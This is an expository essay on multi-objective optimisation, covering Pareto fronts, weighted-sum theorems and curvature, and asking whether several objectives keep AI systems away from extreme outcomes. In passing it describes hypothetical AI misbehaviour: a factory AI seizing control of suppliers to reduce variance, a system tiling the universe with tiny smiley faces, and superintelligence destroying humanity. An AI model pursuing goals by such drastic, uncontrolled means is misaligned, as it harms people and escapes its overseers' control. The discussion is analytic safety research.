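# Does optimising several objectives at once avoid extreme outcomes? Pareto fronts, weighted sums and strong search

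## What does it mean to optimise several objectives, and what counts as an extreme outcome?

Multi-objective optimisation is the study of choices that have to do well on several scales at once. The operators of a hydroelectric reservoir, for example, want electricity, water for the farms downstream and a low risk of flooding. These aims conflict, because storing more water for the irrigation season raises the chance of a flood. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how AI engineers usually handle such conflicts. They combine the objectives into one number, with a reward for each unit of power, say, and a large penalty for a flood. They train a system to maximise that number, look at what it does, and adjust the rewards until the behaviour is acceptable. The multi-objective alternative keeps the scores separate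 and looks for options that cannot be improved on one score without doing worse on another.

Some researchers in AI safety hope that this alternative has a further benefit. A powerful system with a single goal might sacrifice everything else to it, while a system with several goals might have reason to limit how far it pursues each one. Whether this is true depends partly on mathematics that has little to do with AI. The central idea goes back to the economists Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto.

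### The basic terms

An optimiser is any process that searches through options and picks one by its scores. Each option x has an *objective vector*, which lists its score on each of m objectives. Higher scores are better throughout.

y = f(x) = (y₁, y₂, …, yₘ)

The *feasible set* contains all the objective vectors that the optimiser could bring about with the options X open to it.

Y = { f(x) : x in X }

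Two quite different ways of running a dam can have the same objective vector, and then they count as a single point of Y. The definitions that follow depend only on the scores.

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

u dominates v if uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every i, and uⱼ > vⱼ for some j

An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no feasible option dominates it.

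y is Pareto-optimal if y is in Y and no u in Y dominates y

The *Pareto front* is the set of all Pareto-optimal objective vectors.

P = { y in Y : no u in Y dominates y }

A menu of four options and two objectives is enough to show most of what matters.

| Option | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Options that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | none |
| B | 4 | 4 | none |
| C | 0 | 10 | none |
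| D | 3 | 3 | B |

B is better than D on both objectives, so D is ruled out. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, and dominance doesn't determine which of them to choose. For example, A is better than B on objective 1 but worse on objective 2. Scores on a single objective rank all the options from worst to best, but Hayes and colleagues point out that scores on several objectives give only a partial order, so picking one option requires more information about priorities.

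A *weighted sum* is the simplest way to supply that information. It multiplies each score by a fixed non-negative weight and adds the results.

S(y) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₘyₘ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

With weights of 2 and 1, option A scores 20, B scores 12, C scores 10 and D scores 9. This puts all the options in a single ranking, with A at the top. Different weights can give a different ranking.

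A front is *convex* if it is straight or bulges outward, so that some feasible vector always matches or beats a mixture of two feasible vectors.

for all u and v in Y and 0 ≤ t ≤ 1, some z in Y has zᵢ ≥ t·uᵢ + (1 − t)·vᵢ for every i

The menu fails this test because no option reaches (5, 5), the point halfway between A and C. B reaches only (4, 4). The answer changes if the optimiser may randomise, since a coin toss between A and C would average (5, 5). Convexity matters because, by a theorem, every Pareto-optimal point on a convex front is the best one under some weighted sum.

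Whether a front is called convex can depend on whether high or low scores count as good, so this is worth checking in any textbook. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) minimises, as much of the field does, so lower scores are better and the good options lie at the lower left of the picture. The front it calls convex sags toward that corner. If you reverse the sign of every score, the same front bulges toward the upper right and satisfies the tutorial's formula for a *concave* front, though the trade-off is unchanged. The tutorial adds that most of the literature never defines convexity of a front formally. It is safer to check whether mixtures of feasible vectors can beat the feasible vectors themselves than to rely on the word "convex".

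### Why a test of dominance keeps the lopsided options

Option A is Pareto-optimal even though it scores 0 on objective 2. An option that dominated A would have to score at least 10 on objective 1, and no other option does. The same argument applies to the sole best option for any single objective, whatever its other scores, so A would still be Pareto-optimal if its scores were (10, −1,000,000).

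The word "sole" matters here. If we add an option A′ = (10, 1) to the menu, A drops out, because A′ ties with it on objective 1 and beats it on objective 2. But A′ then survives by the same argument, and anyone who disliked A will hardly be happier with A′.

Adding more objectives does not help either. Suppose we add a third objective on which D scores 1 and the other three options score 0. B no longer dominates D, because D is better on the new objective, so all four options are now Pareto-optimal. Leaving ties aside, an extra objective can add options to the Pareto front but never remove them. With a hundred objectives, an option that is the sole best on one and the worst on the other ninety-nine is still Pareto-optimal.

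So an optimiser that can pick any undominated option is as free to pick A as B. Anything that steers it toward B must be either its rule for choosing within the front or the range of options available.

### Three meanings of "extreme"

Writers on this subject use "extreme" for at least three things, and much of the disagreement gets harder to follow when they run together.

A *corner* is a Pareto-optimal point at which at least one objective is at its lowest feasible value. On the menu, A and C are corners, because each has one objective at its highest feasible value and the other at its lowest. At a near-corner, such as A′, the values are close to these extremes. A *compromise*, such as B, is a Pareto-optimal point at which every objective is well above its lowest feasible value. Both terms are relative to what is feasible, so a corner is not always a bad outcome. If every feasible dam policy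 delivered at least 95 per cent of the water the farms need, even the corner that is worst for the farms would do them little harm.

When the feasible set is a polygon, or the equivalent in more dimensions, its *vertices* are its corners. If a weighted sum has a best value on such a set, it reaches that value at a vertex (the fundamental theorem of linear programming). That vertex may be a compromise between the objectives. For example, in the four-sided region with vertices (0, 0), (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10), equal weights give the vertices scores of 0, 10, 14 and 10, so the best point is (7, 7), where both objectives do well. The other three vertices all dominate (0, 0).

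In the remaining sense, an outcome is extreme when the *state of the world* is far from anything familiar. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, use this sense when they write that practically every choice becomes extreme for a superintelligence. They make a comparison with food in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It. Almost everything sold in a modern shop is extreme next to what our ancestors could eat, simply because technology has created so many more options. An AI with far more options than people have would constantly be in situations unlike those in its training.

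An outcome can be extreme in one of these senses and ordinary in another. A reservoir run purely for power, leaving the fields below it dry, is a corner but a familiar sight. A technology that nobody has yet imagined might score (9, 9) and so count as a compromise, even if the world containing it looked very strange, because an objective vector contains only an option's scores, not how it achieves them. From here on, "extreme outcome" means a corner or a near-corner, which is the sense in which optimising several objectives might plausibly offer protection.

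### The case for several objectives

The hope is stated most clearly in work on multi-objective reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does, and in the multi-objective version each reward is a vector instead of a single number. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence, natural and artificial. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the reward should be a vector. They argued that even where a single number could produce intelligent behaviour, using one to build general AI would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical conduct.

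Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, among others, propose that objectives can restrain one another. Earlier safety research gave a system one main objective and one safety objective, which penalised side effects. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* generalises this, so that each objective serves as a safety objective against all the others. A system that pursued human happiness alone might keep people comfortable but confined. If human autonomy were a second objective, confining them would lower the system's score on that objective. Smith and colleagues also favour combining the scores so that losses on any objective weigh more heavily than equal gains, which means a large gain on one objective cannot easily offset a large loss on another. This is a stronger proposal than only requiring the system to stay on the Pareto front.

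They acknowledge several difficulties. Somebody has to put the objectives on comparable scales, or one will dominate the rest. With more objectives, there are exponentially more ways for them to balance out, which may make the system harder to predict. If an agent's values conflict sharply, it might have an incentive to alter or delete some of them. One commenter asked whether the approach was just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective, since a function that turns the vector into one score is itself an objective. The commenter liked the approach because people can inspect the separate scores and change how they are combined while the system runs. Most of the reasons Hayes and colleagues give are similar. They argue that engineers should not settle trade-offs that belong to a government or the public, and that people's priorities change. These are good reasons, but an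 official who can see the whole front can still choose an extreme point on it.

Work on language models also uses this idea. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) defines multi-objective alignment as training against a vector of independent rewards to approximate the Pareto front. Making a model safer can also make it less helpful or worse at reasoning, and the paper attributes this familiar problem partly to combining objectives in a single sum, where they compete.

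### The case that optimisers go to extremes anyway

The best-known statement that optimisation can lead to extreme outcomes comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*. If an objective depends on only k of a situation's n variables, he wrote, a system optimising it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

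An optimiser has no reason to change a variable that is unconnected to its objective. Problems arise when a variable is left out of the objective but can be traded for something in it. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Edge instantiation*. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the problem of giving AI the right goals, had suggested that AIs could aim to make humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with molecule-sized smiley faces. The goal doesn't include the size of a smile, but smaller smiles leave room for more of them, so the system maximises their number by making each one as small as possible.

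Not everyone finds Russell's generalisation obvious. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, grants that it is likely to hold when a system pushes a quantity to unusual values, and asks what happens when the target is modest. A factory AI could make 10 widgets in the conventional way, 15 by working efficiently, 10,000 by dominating the industry or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. If its designers ask for 15, it seems to have no reason to do anything drastic. But let its utility be −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, and let chance disturb production. The expected utility is then

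−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

Ordinary competence is enough to bring the second term to zero. The first term improves whenever the AI makes production more predictable, for example by building spare capacity or seizing control of its suppliers, and there is always a little more variance to remove. So a modest target can still reward unusual measures. But the example assumes that the AI's objectives don't penalise seizing control, and such a penalty is the sort of objective Smith and colleagues would add to the list.

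The two camps partly agree here. Russell's remark is about variables that the objective leaves out, and one answer is to leave nothing out. Yudkowsky accepts this in principle, because an agent whose goals covered everything that people value would have no valued variable left free to push to an extreme. He and Soares doubt that anyone will manage it. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the site If Anyone Builds It, they imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a taste for novelty and so repeats the same "best" day for ever. They do not expect this to happen, but the thought experiment shows that a long list of values does little good if it lacks a crucial one.

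This doesn't explain option A, where objective 2 is on the list and still gets nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares also make a broader claim that applies to listed objectives, which is that the best solution to any given problem "tends to occur at the extremes". If Anyone Builds It supports this with the fundamental theorem of linear programming, and adds that many other problems resemble the linear case closely enough for something similar to hold. The theorem is sound, but it shows only that a best solution lies at a vertex. In the four-sided region above, equal weights led to the vertex (7, 7), which gives both objectives something, while weights of 3 and 1 lead to (10, 0), which scores 30 against 28 for (7, 7). Showing that some objective gets nothing takes a further argument about the weights and the shape of the feasible set.

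## Is every Pareto-optimal choice the best one under some weighted sum?

On a convex front, every Pareto-optimal point is the best one under some weighted sum. Anything we can prove about the best points under weighted sums therefore also applies to an optimiser that is told to pick any Pareto-optimal point and is never given weights.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the front is convex and p is a Pareto-optimal point. Then there are weights, none of them negative and at least one above zero, for which

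w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ ≥ w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₘyₘ for every y in Y

Economists regard this as a textbook result, and *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) refers readers to the standard graduate text for it. The proof relies on the separating hyperplane theorem from geometry. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The theorem is that if two convex sets have no point in common, there is a flat surface with one set on each side of it. The surface is a straight line with two objectives and a plane with three.

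The first of the two sets, G, contains every vector that is better than p on all the objectives, whether or not it is feasible. With two objectives, this is the region above and to the right of p. G is convex because any mixture of two vectors in G is also better than p on every objective.

The other set, R, contains every vector that some feasible vector matches or beats, so it includes Y and everything below and to the left of Y. R is also convex. If feasible vectors u and v match or beat two members of R, then any mixture of u and v matches or beats the same mixture of those members. Because the front is convex, some feasible vector matches or beats the mixture of u and v, so the mixture of the two members is in R.

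G and R cannot overlap. If a vector were in both, it would be better than p on every objective, and some feasible vector would match or beat it. That feasible vector would then dominate p, which is impossible because p is Pareto-optimal. So a separating surface exists, which means that there are numbers w₁, …, wₘ, not all zero, and a constant c such that the weighted sum S satisfies

S(v) ≥ c for every v in G, and S(v) ≤ c for every v in R

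None of these numbers can be negative. If w₁ were negative, we could take any vector in G and keep raising its first score. The vector would stay in G, since it only gets better, but its weighted sum would fall without limit and eventually drop below c, contradicting the first inequality.

We still need to show that p itself scores c. Since p is feasible, it is in R, so S(p) is at most c. Adding any positive amount, however small, to every score of p gives a vector in G, whose weighted sum is at least c, so S(p) cannot be less than c. No feasible vector scores more than c, so p is the best point under these weights.

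Without convexity, a Pareto-optimal choice may not be the best one under any weighted sum. On the earlier menu, option B at (4, 4) is Pareto-optimal. But (10, 0) and (0, 10) average (5, 5), so under any weights at least one of them scores higher than B.

### From weights back to points

Conversely, any feasible point that maximises a weighted sum with all positive weights is Pareto-optimal. If another feasible point u dominated it, u would be at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Because every weight is positive, u would have a higher weighted sum, which is a contradiction. This argument doesn't use convexity, so it works for a feasible set of any shape.

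Maximising a weighted sum can pick a dominated option if a weight is zero. With weights of 1 and 0, A = (10, 0) and A′ = (10, 1) both score 10, so the optimiser may pick A even though A′ dominates it. When some weights are zero, the chosen option is only guaranteed to be *weakly* Pareto optimal, which means that no feasible option is better on every objective.

In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked out what this means for reinforcement learning problems with finitely many situations and actions. The options are policies, or rules for acting in each situation. If the system may randomise its actions, the achievable vectors form a convex polytope (a polygon, or its equivalent in more dimensions), and maximising weighted sums with strictly positive weights yields all the Pareto-optimal policies and no others. Allowing zero weights adds the policies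 that are only weakly Pareto-optimal. If the system has to act deterministically, some Pareto-optimal policies may not maximise any weighted sum.

### The corner of a quarter disc

When the front is curved, strictly positive weights can miss a Pareto-optimal point even though the feasible set is convex. Let x and y be the scores on two objectives, and let the feasible set be the quarter disc

x² + y² ≤ 1, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

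The front is the arc from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The best point for weights a and b is the last point on the arc that the line ax + by = c touches as c increases. The line is tangent to the circle there, so it is perpendicular to the radius. It is also perpendicular to the direction (a, b), so the point lies in that direction from the centre.

(x, y) = (a, b) / √(a² + b²)

So the point (x, y) is best when the weights are in the ratio x : y. For example, (0.6, 0.8) is best under weights of 3 and 4, and roughly (0.71, 0.71) is best under equal weights.

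The same formula gives the corner (1, 0) only when the weight on y is exactly zero. Weights of 100 and 1 give about (0.99995, 0.01), which is very close to the corner but not on it. This is because a small step from the corner gains much more y than it loses x. Moving along the arc from (1, 0) until y reaches 0.1 lowers x by about 0.005, so the gain is 20 times the loss. The ratio is 200 if we stop at y = 0.01, and 2,000 at y = 0.001. So for any positive weight on y, however small, a short enough step away from the corner increases the weighted sum.

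Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, a study for the US Air Force, proposed a definition that excludes such points. A Pareto-optimal point p is *proper* if there is some finite number M that limits how good a bargain any departure from p can be. More exactly, whenever a feasible y is better than p on an objective i, there must be an objective j on which y is worse and

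(yᵢ − pᵢ) / (pⱼ − yⱼ) ≤ M

At (1, 0) no finite M is large enough, so this corner is improper. Geoffrion thought such a point would seem undesirable to anyone who still wanted more of the objective that could be improved with so little loss in the other.

He then proved that any point that is best under strictly positive weights is proper. With two objectives, M need be no larger than the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller, so weights of 100 and 1 lead to a point where no gain is more than 100 times the loss. If the options form a convex set and each objective is a concave function of them (roughly, if there are no increasing returns), then every proper point is also best under some strictly positive weights.

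Positive weights can still lead to a corner. *Proper Efficiency and the Linear Vector Maximum Problem* shows that in linear problems every Pareto-optimal point is proper. In the earlier four-sided region, moving from (10, 0) to (7, 7) gains 7 on one objective and loses 3 on the other. Because the gain is limited relative to the loss, weights of 3 and 1 are enough to keep the optimiser at (10, 0). An objective can therefore have a positive weight and still end up at zero, depending on how the front curves near the corner.

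Improper points are usually close to proper ones. Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell showed in 1953 that every Pareto-optimal point of a closed convex set is a limit of points that are each best under some weighted sum with strictly positive weights. Being such a limit doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality, however. Che and colleagues describe a feasible set with three objectives in which one such limit is dominated.

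Their own exact version uses several rounds of weights. The optimiser maximises one weighted sum, in which some weights may be zero, then maximises another among the points that tied for best, and so on. There are at most as many rounds as objectives, and in the last round every weight is positive. A point of a closed convex set is Pareto-optimal if and only if it remains after some such sequence of rounds. On the quarter disc, weights of 1 and 0 leave only (1, 0), so the next round has nothing to remove. A and A′ tie under weights of 1 and 0, and a further round with positive weights removes A.

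### Ties on a straight stretch

Weights can also fail to settle the choice when several points tie for the best score. Suppose the front is the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). With unequal weights, the best point is one end or the other. With equal weights, every point on the line has the same score, so (5, 5) is a best point, as the theorem requires, but so are both ends.

Qiu and colleagues therefore describe weighted sums as hard to control, even when such sums can in principle find every Pareto-optimal policy. They prefer a rule that minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable score on each objective. On the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), this rule with equal weights selects only (5, 5).

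Another proposal, from the user cousin_it in the comments on abramdemski's *Complete Class* (2018), an essay about the foundations of decision theory, keeps the weighted sums and adds to them. It describes how several AIs could merge into one whose choices reach any point on their shared Pareto front. Weighted sums of their utility functions reach all the pointy parts of the front. Tie-breaks, such as "maximise U + V, and among the ties maximise U", reach some points at the edges of flat parts. The AIs can reach the rest by choosing at random which of these rules the merged AI will follow.

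Tie-breaks are needed when the front changes smoothly from flat to curved, which is the case cousin_it had in mind. The point where the flat part ends ties with the rest of the flat part under one set of weights, and any other weights choose a different point, so only a tie-break can single it out. Another commenter, jessicata, had doubted that tie-breaks were necessary, since any point on a flat face is a mixture of the face's corners. That is true of a polygon, but jessicata agreed that the smooth case needs them.

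Randomising between the ends of a flat part can produce any average along it. For example, a fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each objective 5 on average, but each toss still ends at a corner, with one objective at 10 and the other at 0.

### Where the theorem comes from

Several fields have versions of this result, each with its own kind of objective. In statistics, the objectives correspond to the possible states of the world. A decision procedure has a risk of error in each state, and a *Bayes solution* minimises the average of these risks, weighted by the probabilities that some prior assigns to the states. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under weak conditions, for every procedure that is not a Bayes solution, there is a Bayes solution that does at least as well in every state.

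*Complete Class* illustrates this with four actions and two possible worlds. Three of the actions are worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in the two worlds, and all three dominate the fourth. None of the three dominates another, but (2, 2) is not the best choice under any prior. Tossing a coin to choose between the other two is better on average in both worlds, with an expected value of (5.5, 5.5).

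In economics, the objectives are people's levels of welfare. According to the second welfare theorem, under suitable convexity assumptions, competitive markets can reach any Pareto-optimal allocation of goods if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. The proof again uses a separating surface, whose coefficients become the prices.

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each member of a group ranks lotteries by expected utility and that the group does too. If the group also respects unanimous preferences, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that this still holds approximately if the group slightly violates unanimity. Suppose the group may rate x below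 y by at most ε when every member likes x at least as much as y. Its utility function is then always within ε/2 of some weighted sum. On a scale from 0 to 100, a group that violated unanimity by up to 2 points would stay within 1 point of a weighted sum.

Harsanyi's weights are the same for every choice the group faces because he assumed that the group has a single utility function. Someone torn between conflicting values may not have one. The researcher Stuart Armstrong offered a version without this assumption, which Nisan (2013) restated on the forum LessWrong in *A fungibility theorem*. In this version, the objectives are one person's values, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilisation. The options are policies for the rest of the person's life. The person can mix any two policies by choosing between them at random, so the feasible set is convex.

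The theorem gives a practical reason to adopt weights. If your present policy doesn't maximise any weighted sum of your values, it isn't Pareto-optimal, so some other policy would give you more of one value without giving up any of the others. Once you have weights, their ratios are the rates at which to trade one value for another. Nisan thought this also gave philanthropists a good reason not to split their donations among charities. An appendix to the post adds that the list of values must be finite and that a Pareto-optimal policy may not exist, though one does if the feasible set is closed and bounded.

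One commenter doubted that Pareto optimality was even desirable for some lists of values. Suppose that the values are food and water, each counted up to 1,000 units, and that you survive for

0.001 × food + 0.001 × water + the smaller of the two

days. You can have either 1,000 units of whichever resource you weight more heavily, or 100 units of each. Any weighted sum favours the 1,000 units, and you die after one day. With 100 of each you would have lived for just over 100 days. Randomising doesn't help. If a coin toss decided which resource you got 1,000 of, you would average 500 of each, which dominates 100 of each and kills you just as quickly.

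Others replied that the list should have contained survival instead of food and water. That answers the example, but it also shows how much the theorem depends on choosing values whose averages are worth maximising. The commenter thought the person's overall utility could be a more complicated function of the values than a weighted sum.

### One menu or many

Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, objected that the theorem covers only one choice from one menu. Anyone who faces many menus needs a rule for choosing from each. A rule can pick a Pareto-optimal point every time without maximising any fixed weighted sum, because different menus may require different weights.

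Suppose the operators of a reservoir divide its water between power and irrigation. In an ordinary year they can reach any point on the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), where the first number is power. In a high-water year the same release generates twice as much power, so the line runs from (20, 0) to (0, 10). If the operators maximise the product of the two scores (the *Nash product*, from bargaining theory), they choose (5, 5) in an ordinary year and (10, 5) in a high-water year, splitting the water equally both times. Both points are Pareto-optimal, but (5, 5) is best only under weights of 1 and 1, and (10, 5) only under weights of 1 and 2. Operators who kept the equal weights in a high-water year would choose (20, 0), which leaves no water for irrigation.

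Nisan replied that a person with a prior over the menus can choose a whole policy in advance, so there is only one menu. If the two kinds of year are equally likely, splitting the water equally gives an average of (7.5, 5). Giving all the water to the farms in ordinary years and all of it to the turbines in high-water years would average (10, 5), with more power and just as much irrigation. So the equal split isn't Pareto-optimal when the options are whole policies, and the theorem applies to the Pareto-optimal policies. Weights of 2 and 3, for example, lead to the all-or-nothing policy.

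The reply works mathematically, but it counts against the hope that Pareto optimality will encourage moderation, because the better policy chooses an extreme allocation every year. That policy is better only if the farmers care about average irrigation, and they may not, since a farm that gets no water every other year may go out of business.

Wei Dai replied that the same difficulty arises with the prior. The operators could apply their rule to whole policies by maximising the product of the *average* scores. If nine years in ten are ordinary, this gives averages of (5.5, 5.5), which are best under weights of 1 and 1. If nine years in ten are high-water years, it gives (10, 5), which needs weights of 1 and 2. So no single weighted sum reproduces the rule under every prior. He saw this as a reason not to conclude from Pareto optimality alone that people should become expected-utility maximisers.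 They might have to find the right option by another method before they could work out the weights, and using those weights to find the same option again would be redundant.

Nisan later added a note to the post, accepting that whether a policy looks like an improvement depends on a person's beliefs, and that it isn't clear whether to use their present or past beliefs. The two of them also traced part of their disagreement to an ambiguity, since an agent's policy may maximise a function that the agent never calculates. Jessicata made much the same criticism of *Complete Class* in 2018, and abramdemski agreed. The theorem can be used to describe a Pareto-optimal outcome as the maximum of a weighted sum, but the agents may have reached that outcome in some other way.

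The objection does not affect which option the optimiser picks from a single, known menu. It matters when the menu changes, because weights that fit the optimiser's past choices may not fit its next one.

### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the members of the group agree about probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an AI that acts for two parties who disagree about them. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour of the cake, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

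If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet on the colour. But a robot that sees the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot carry out the bet. Whatever the colour, it gives the whole cake to Bob if Alice's share of the weight is below a third, and to Alice if her share is above two thirds. In between, it cuts the cake in half. At exactly a third or two thirds, two options tie, but however the robot breaks the ties, either Alice or Bob expects no more than 20.

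The original theorem still holds for policies chosen in advance, if each party's expected utility is calculated from that party's own beliefs. The weights on those expectations are fixed. Critch and Russell proved that, as a result, the weights on the parties' utilities have to change as the robot makes observations:

new weight of a party = its original weight × the probability that it gave to what the robot has observed

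If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake makes the ratio of their weights 0.9 to 0.1. Giving the whole cake to Alice then scores 27, cutting it in half scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. When the parties have the same beliefs, their weights change by the same factor, so the ratio stays fixed and Harsanyi's formula is correct.

Over a long series of observations, a party whose predictions are poor could lose nearly all its influence, which abramdemski considered rather harsh as a system of government. Even with one cake, the bet replaces a compromise with an extreme outcome, where one person gets all the cake and the other gets none. The bet is also attractive only because both of them are so confident about the cake's colour. If the cake is equally likely to be red or green, each gets 15 on average, less than the 20 each would get from sharing it.

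## When does a weighted sum pick a corner, and when a compromise?

Whether the best point under a weighted sum is a corner or a compromise depends mostly on how sharply the front curves. On the quarter disc, weights of 3 and 4 give (0.6, 0.8), where both objectives have high values. On the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), the same weights give (0, 10), where the first objective is zero.

### From a straight front to a round one

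A single family of shapes includes both the straight line and the arc. Let x and y be the scores on two objectives, and let the feasible set be

x^p + y^p ≤ 1, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

At p = 1 the front is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and at p = 2 it is the arc of the quarter disc. As p grows, the front moves out towards (1, 1), where the objectives would no longer conflict. When p is below 1, the front bends inward, which raises separate problems.

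The optimiser maximises wx + (1 − w)y, for some w between 0 and 1. Suppose it gives up a little x to gain some y. To stay on the front, it has to keep x^p + y^p equal to 1, so the small changes dx and dy satisfy

p·x^(p − 1)·dx + p·y^(p − 1)·dy = 0

Each unit of x therefore buys (x/y)^(p − 1) units of y. The unit of x was worth w to the optimiser, and the y it buys is worth (1 − w)(x/y)^(p − 1). At the best point these two values are equal, because otherwise a small step one way or the other would raise the weighted sum. Solving for the ratio of the scores gives

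y/x = ((1 − w)/w)^(1/(p − 1)), for p > 1

With w = 0.6, x gets one and a half times the weight of y. The table gives the optimum at this weight for several values of p, and the value of w at which y falls to 2 per cent of x.

| p | Choice at w = 0.6 | w at which y is 2% of x |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0.89, 0.78) | 0.99999 |
| 2 | (0.83, 0.55) | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | (0.84, 0.37) | 0.88 |
| 1.1 | (0.99, 0.02) | 0.60 |
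| 1 | (1, 0) | no such w |

The same mild preference for x produces a compromise at p = 2 and a near-corner at p = 1.1, where y is less than 2 per cent of x. At p = 1, giving up one unit of x always gains one unit of y, so the optimiser chooses only x whenever w is above 0.5.

For any p above 1, the corner (1, 0) is improper in Geoffrion's sense, as it was on the quarter disc, so y stays above zero as long as it has some weight. But at p = 1.1 this makes little practical difference. The front is nearly straight, with its midpoint at (0.53, 0.53) instead of (0.5, 0.5), so the optimum is still close to a corner unless the weights are nearly equal.

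### How much a small change of weight matters

A 1 per cent change in the ratio of the weights changes the ratio of the scores by about 1/(p − 1) per cent, which is 1 per cent at p = 2 and 10 per cent at p = 1.1. On the quarter disc, where p = 2, raising w from 0.4 to 0.6 moves the chosen point from (0.55, 0.83) to (0.83, 0.55). At p = 1.1, the same change moves it from (0.02, 0.99) to (0.99, 0.02), almost from one end of the front to the other.

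Economists use the same curves to describe a producer who can make several things from one set of resources. The producer maximises revenue, so prices take the place of weights. Van der Mensbrugghe's (2019) workshop slides give the division of land among uses and of exports among destinations as examples. The Open University's *Introduction to CET Functions* measures the curvature by how far the mix of outputs, such as apples and oranges, shifts when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. It also explains that when the curve is flat, switching from one product to the other involves little loss. On a nearly straight front, resources move between objectives with almost no loss, so very little keeps the optimum in the middle.

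This can mislead anyone who explores a front by trying different weights. In lecture notes from MIT, de Weck and Willcox warn that evenly spread weights do not always produce evenly spread solutions. Suppose an engineer tries w = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 at p = 1.1. Eight of the nine attempts end at a near-corner, and only w = 0.5 gives a compromise. The engineer might conclude that compromises are rare, though they make up most of the front.

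Small changes of weight can also produce drastically different behaviour once engineers retrain the system, according to *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example, a submarine has two objectives, to find valuable treasure and to reach it quickly. The treasures lie on both the left and the right of the map, so two policies that are neighbours on the front can send the submarine in opposite directions even though their scores are close. If one side were another country's waters, that difference would matter a great deal, but neither score would reflect it. A well-rounded front keeps the scores stable when the weights change slightly, but not necessarily the behaviour.

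In robot experiments, weighted sums can also be sensitive to the choice of weight. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) compared a weighted sum with a method that ranks preferences in order of priority. Over four requested routes, with 40 trials at each setting, the weighted sum matched the best results only when its weight was close to 1. At large weights the robot succeeded about as often as it had without steering, but only because it had stopped following the requested preference. The best weight also depended on the size of the steering steps. A weight of 1 was best at a step size of 8, but success dropped to 55.6 per cent at a step size of 32. A weight of 0.1 still worked at the largest step size but did worse at the smallest. Step size is part of the algorithm, so the shape of the front can't fully explain these results. The paper's own method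 had no significant advantage in average success, but its results were more repeatable and less sensitive to the settings.

### Flat sides and vertices

Linear programming maximises a weighted sum over a region with flat sides. If the region is bounded, at least one best point is always a vertex. This is because when the line of equal scores slides outward, it last touches the region either at a single vertex or along a whole side, which has a vertex at each end.

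On the earlier four-sided region, the compromise (7, 7) is best for every w from 0.3 to 0.7. The second objective is 7 at w = 0.69 but falls to 0 at w = 0.71. On a front with flat sides, the choice therefore stays the same over wide ranges of weights and jumps suddenly between them.

Whether the vertices are corners depends largely on how many resources are scarce. We can describe the four-sided region by two limits on resources:

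7x + 3y ≤ 70 and 3x + 7y ≤ 70

At (7, 7) both resources run out together. If only the first were limited, the front would be a single straight line from (10, 0) to about (0, 23.3), with a corner at each end.

The same reasoning works for m objectives that cannot fall below zero and draw on k limited resources at fixed rates. The region has m dimensions, so at least m of its flat boundaries meet at each vertex. At most k of these are resource limits, so at least m − k objectives are zero there. If a hundred objectives share a single budget, at least ninety-nine get nothing at any vertex. When there are fewer limited resources than objectives, the fundamental theorem of linear programming therefore supports the claim that best solutions lie at extremes, in the sense of leaving some objectives with nothing. With as many scarce resources as objectives, a vertex can give something to all of them.

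The polytopes that Qiu and colleagues found in reinforcement learning are flat-sided in this way. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that deterministic policies can reach all the vertices when later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Luo and Pappas (2026) give the corresponding result for long-run averages in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*.

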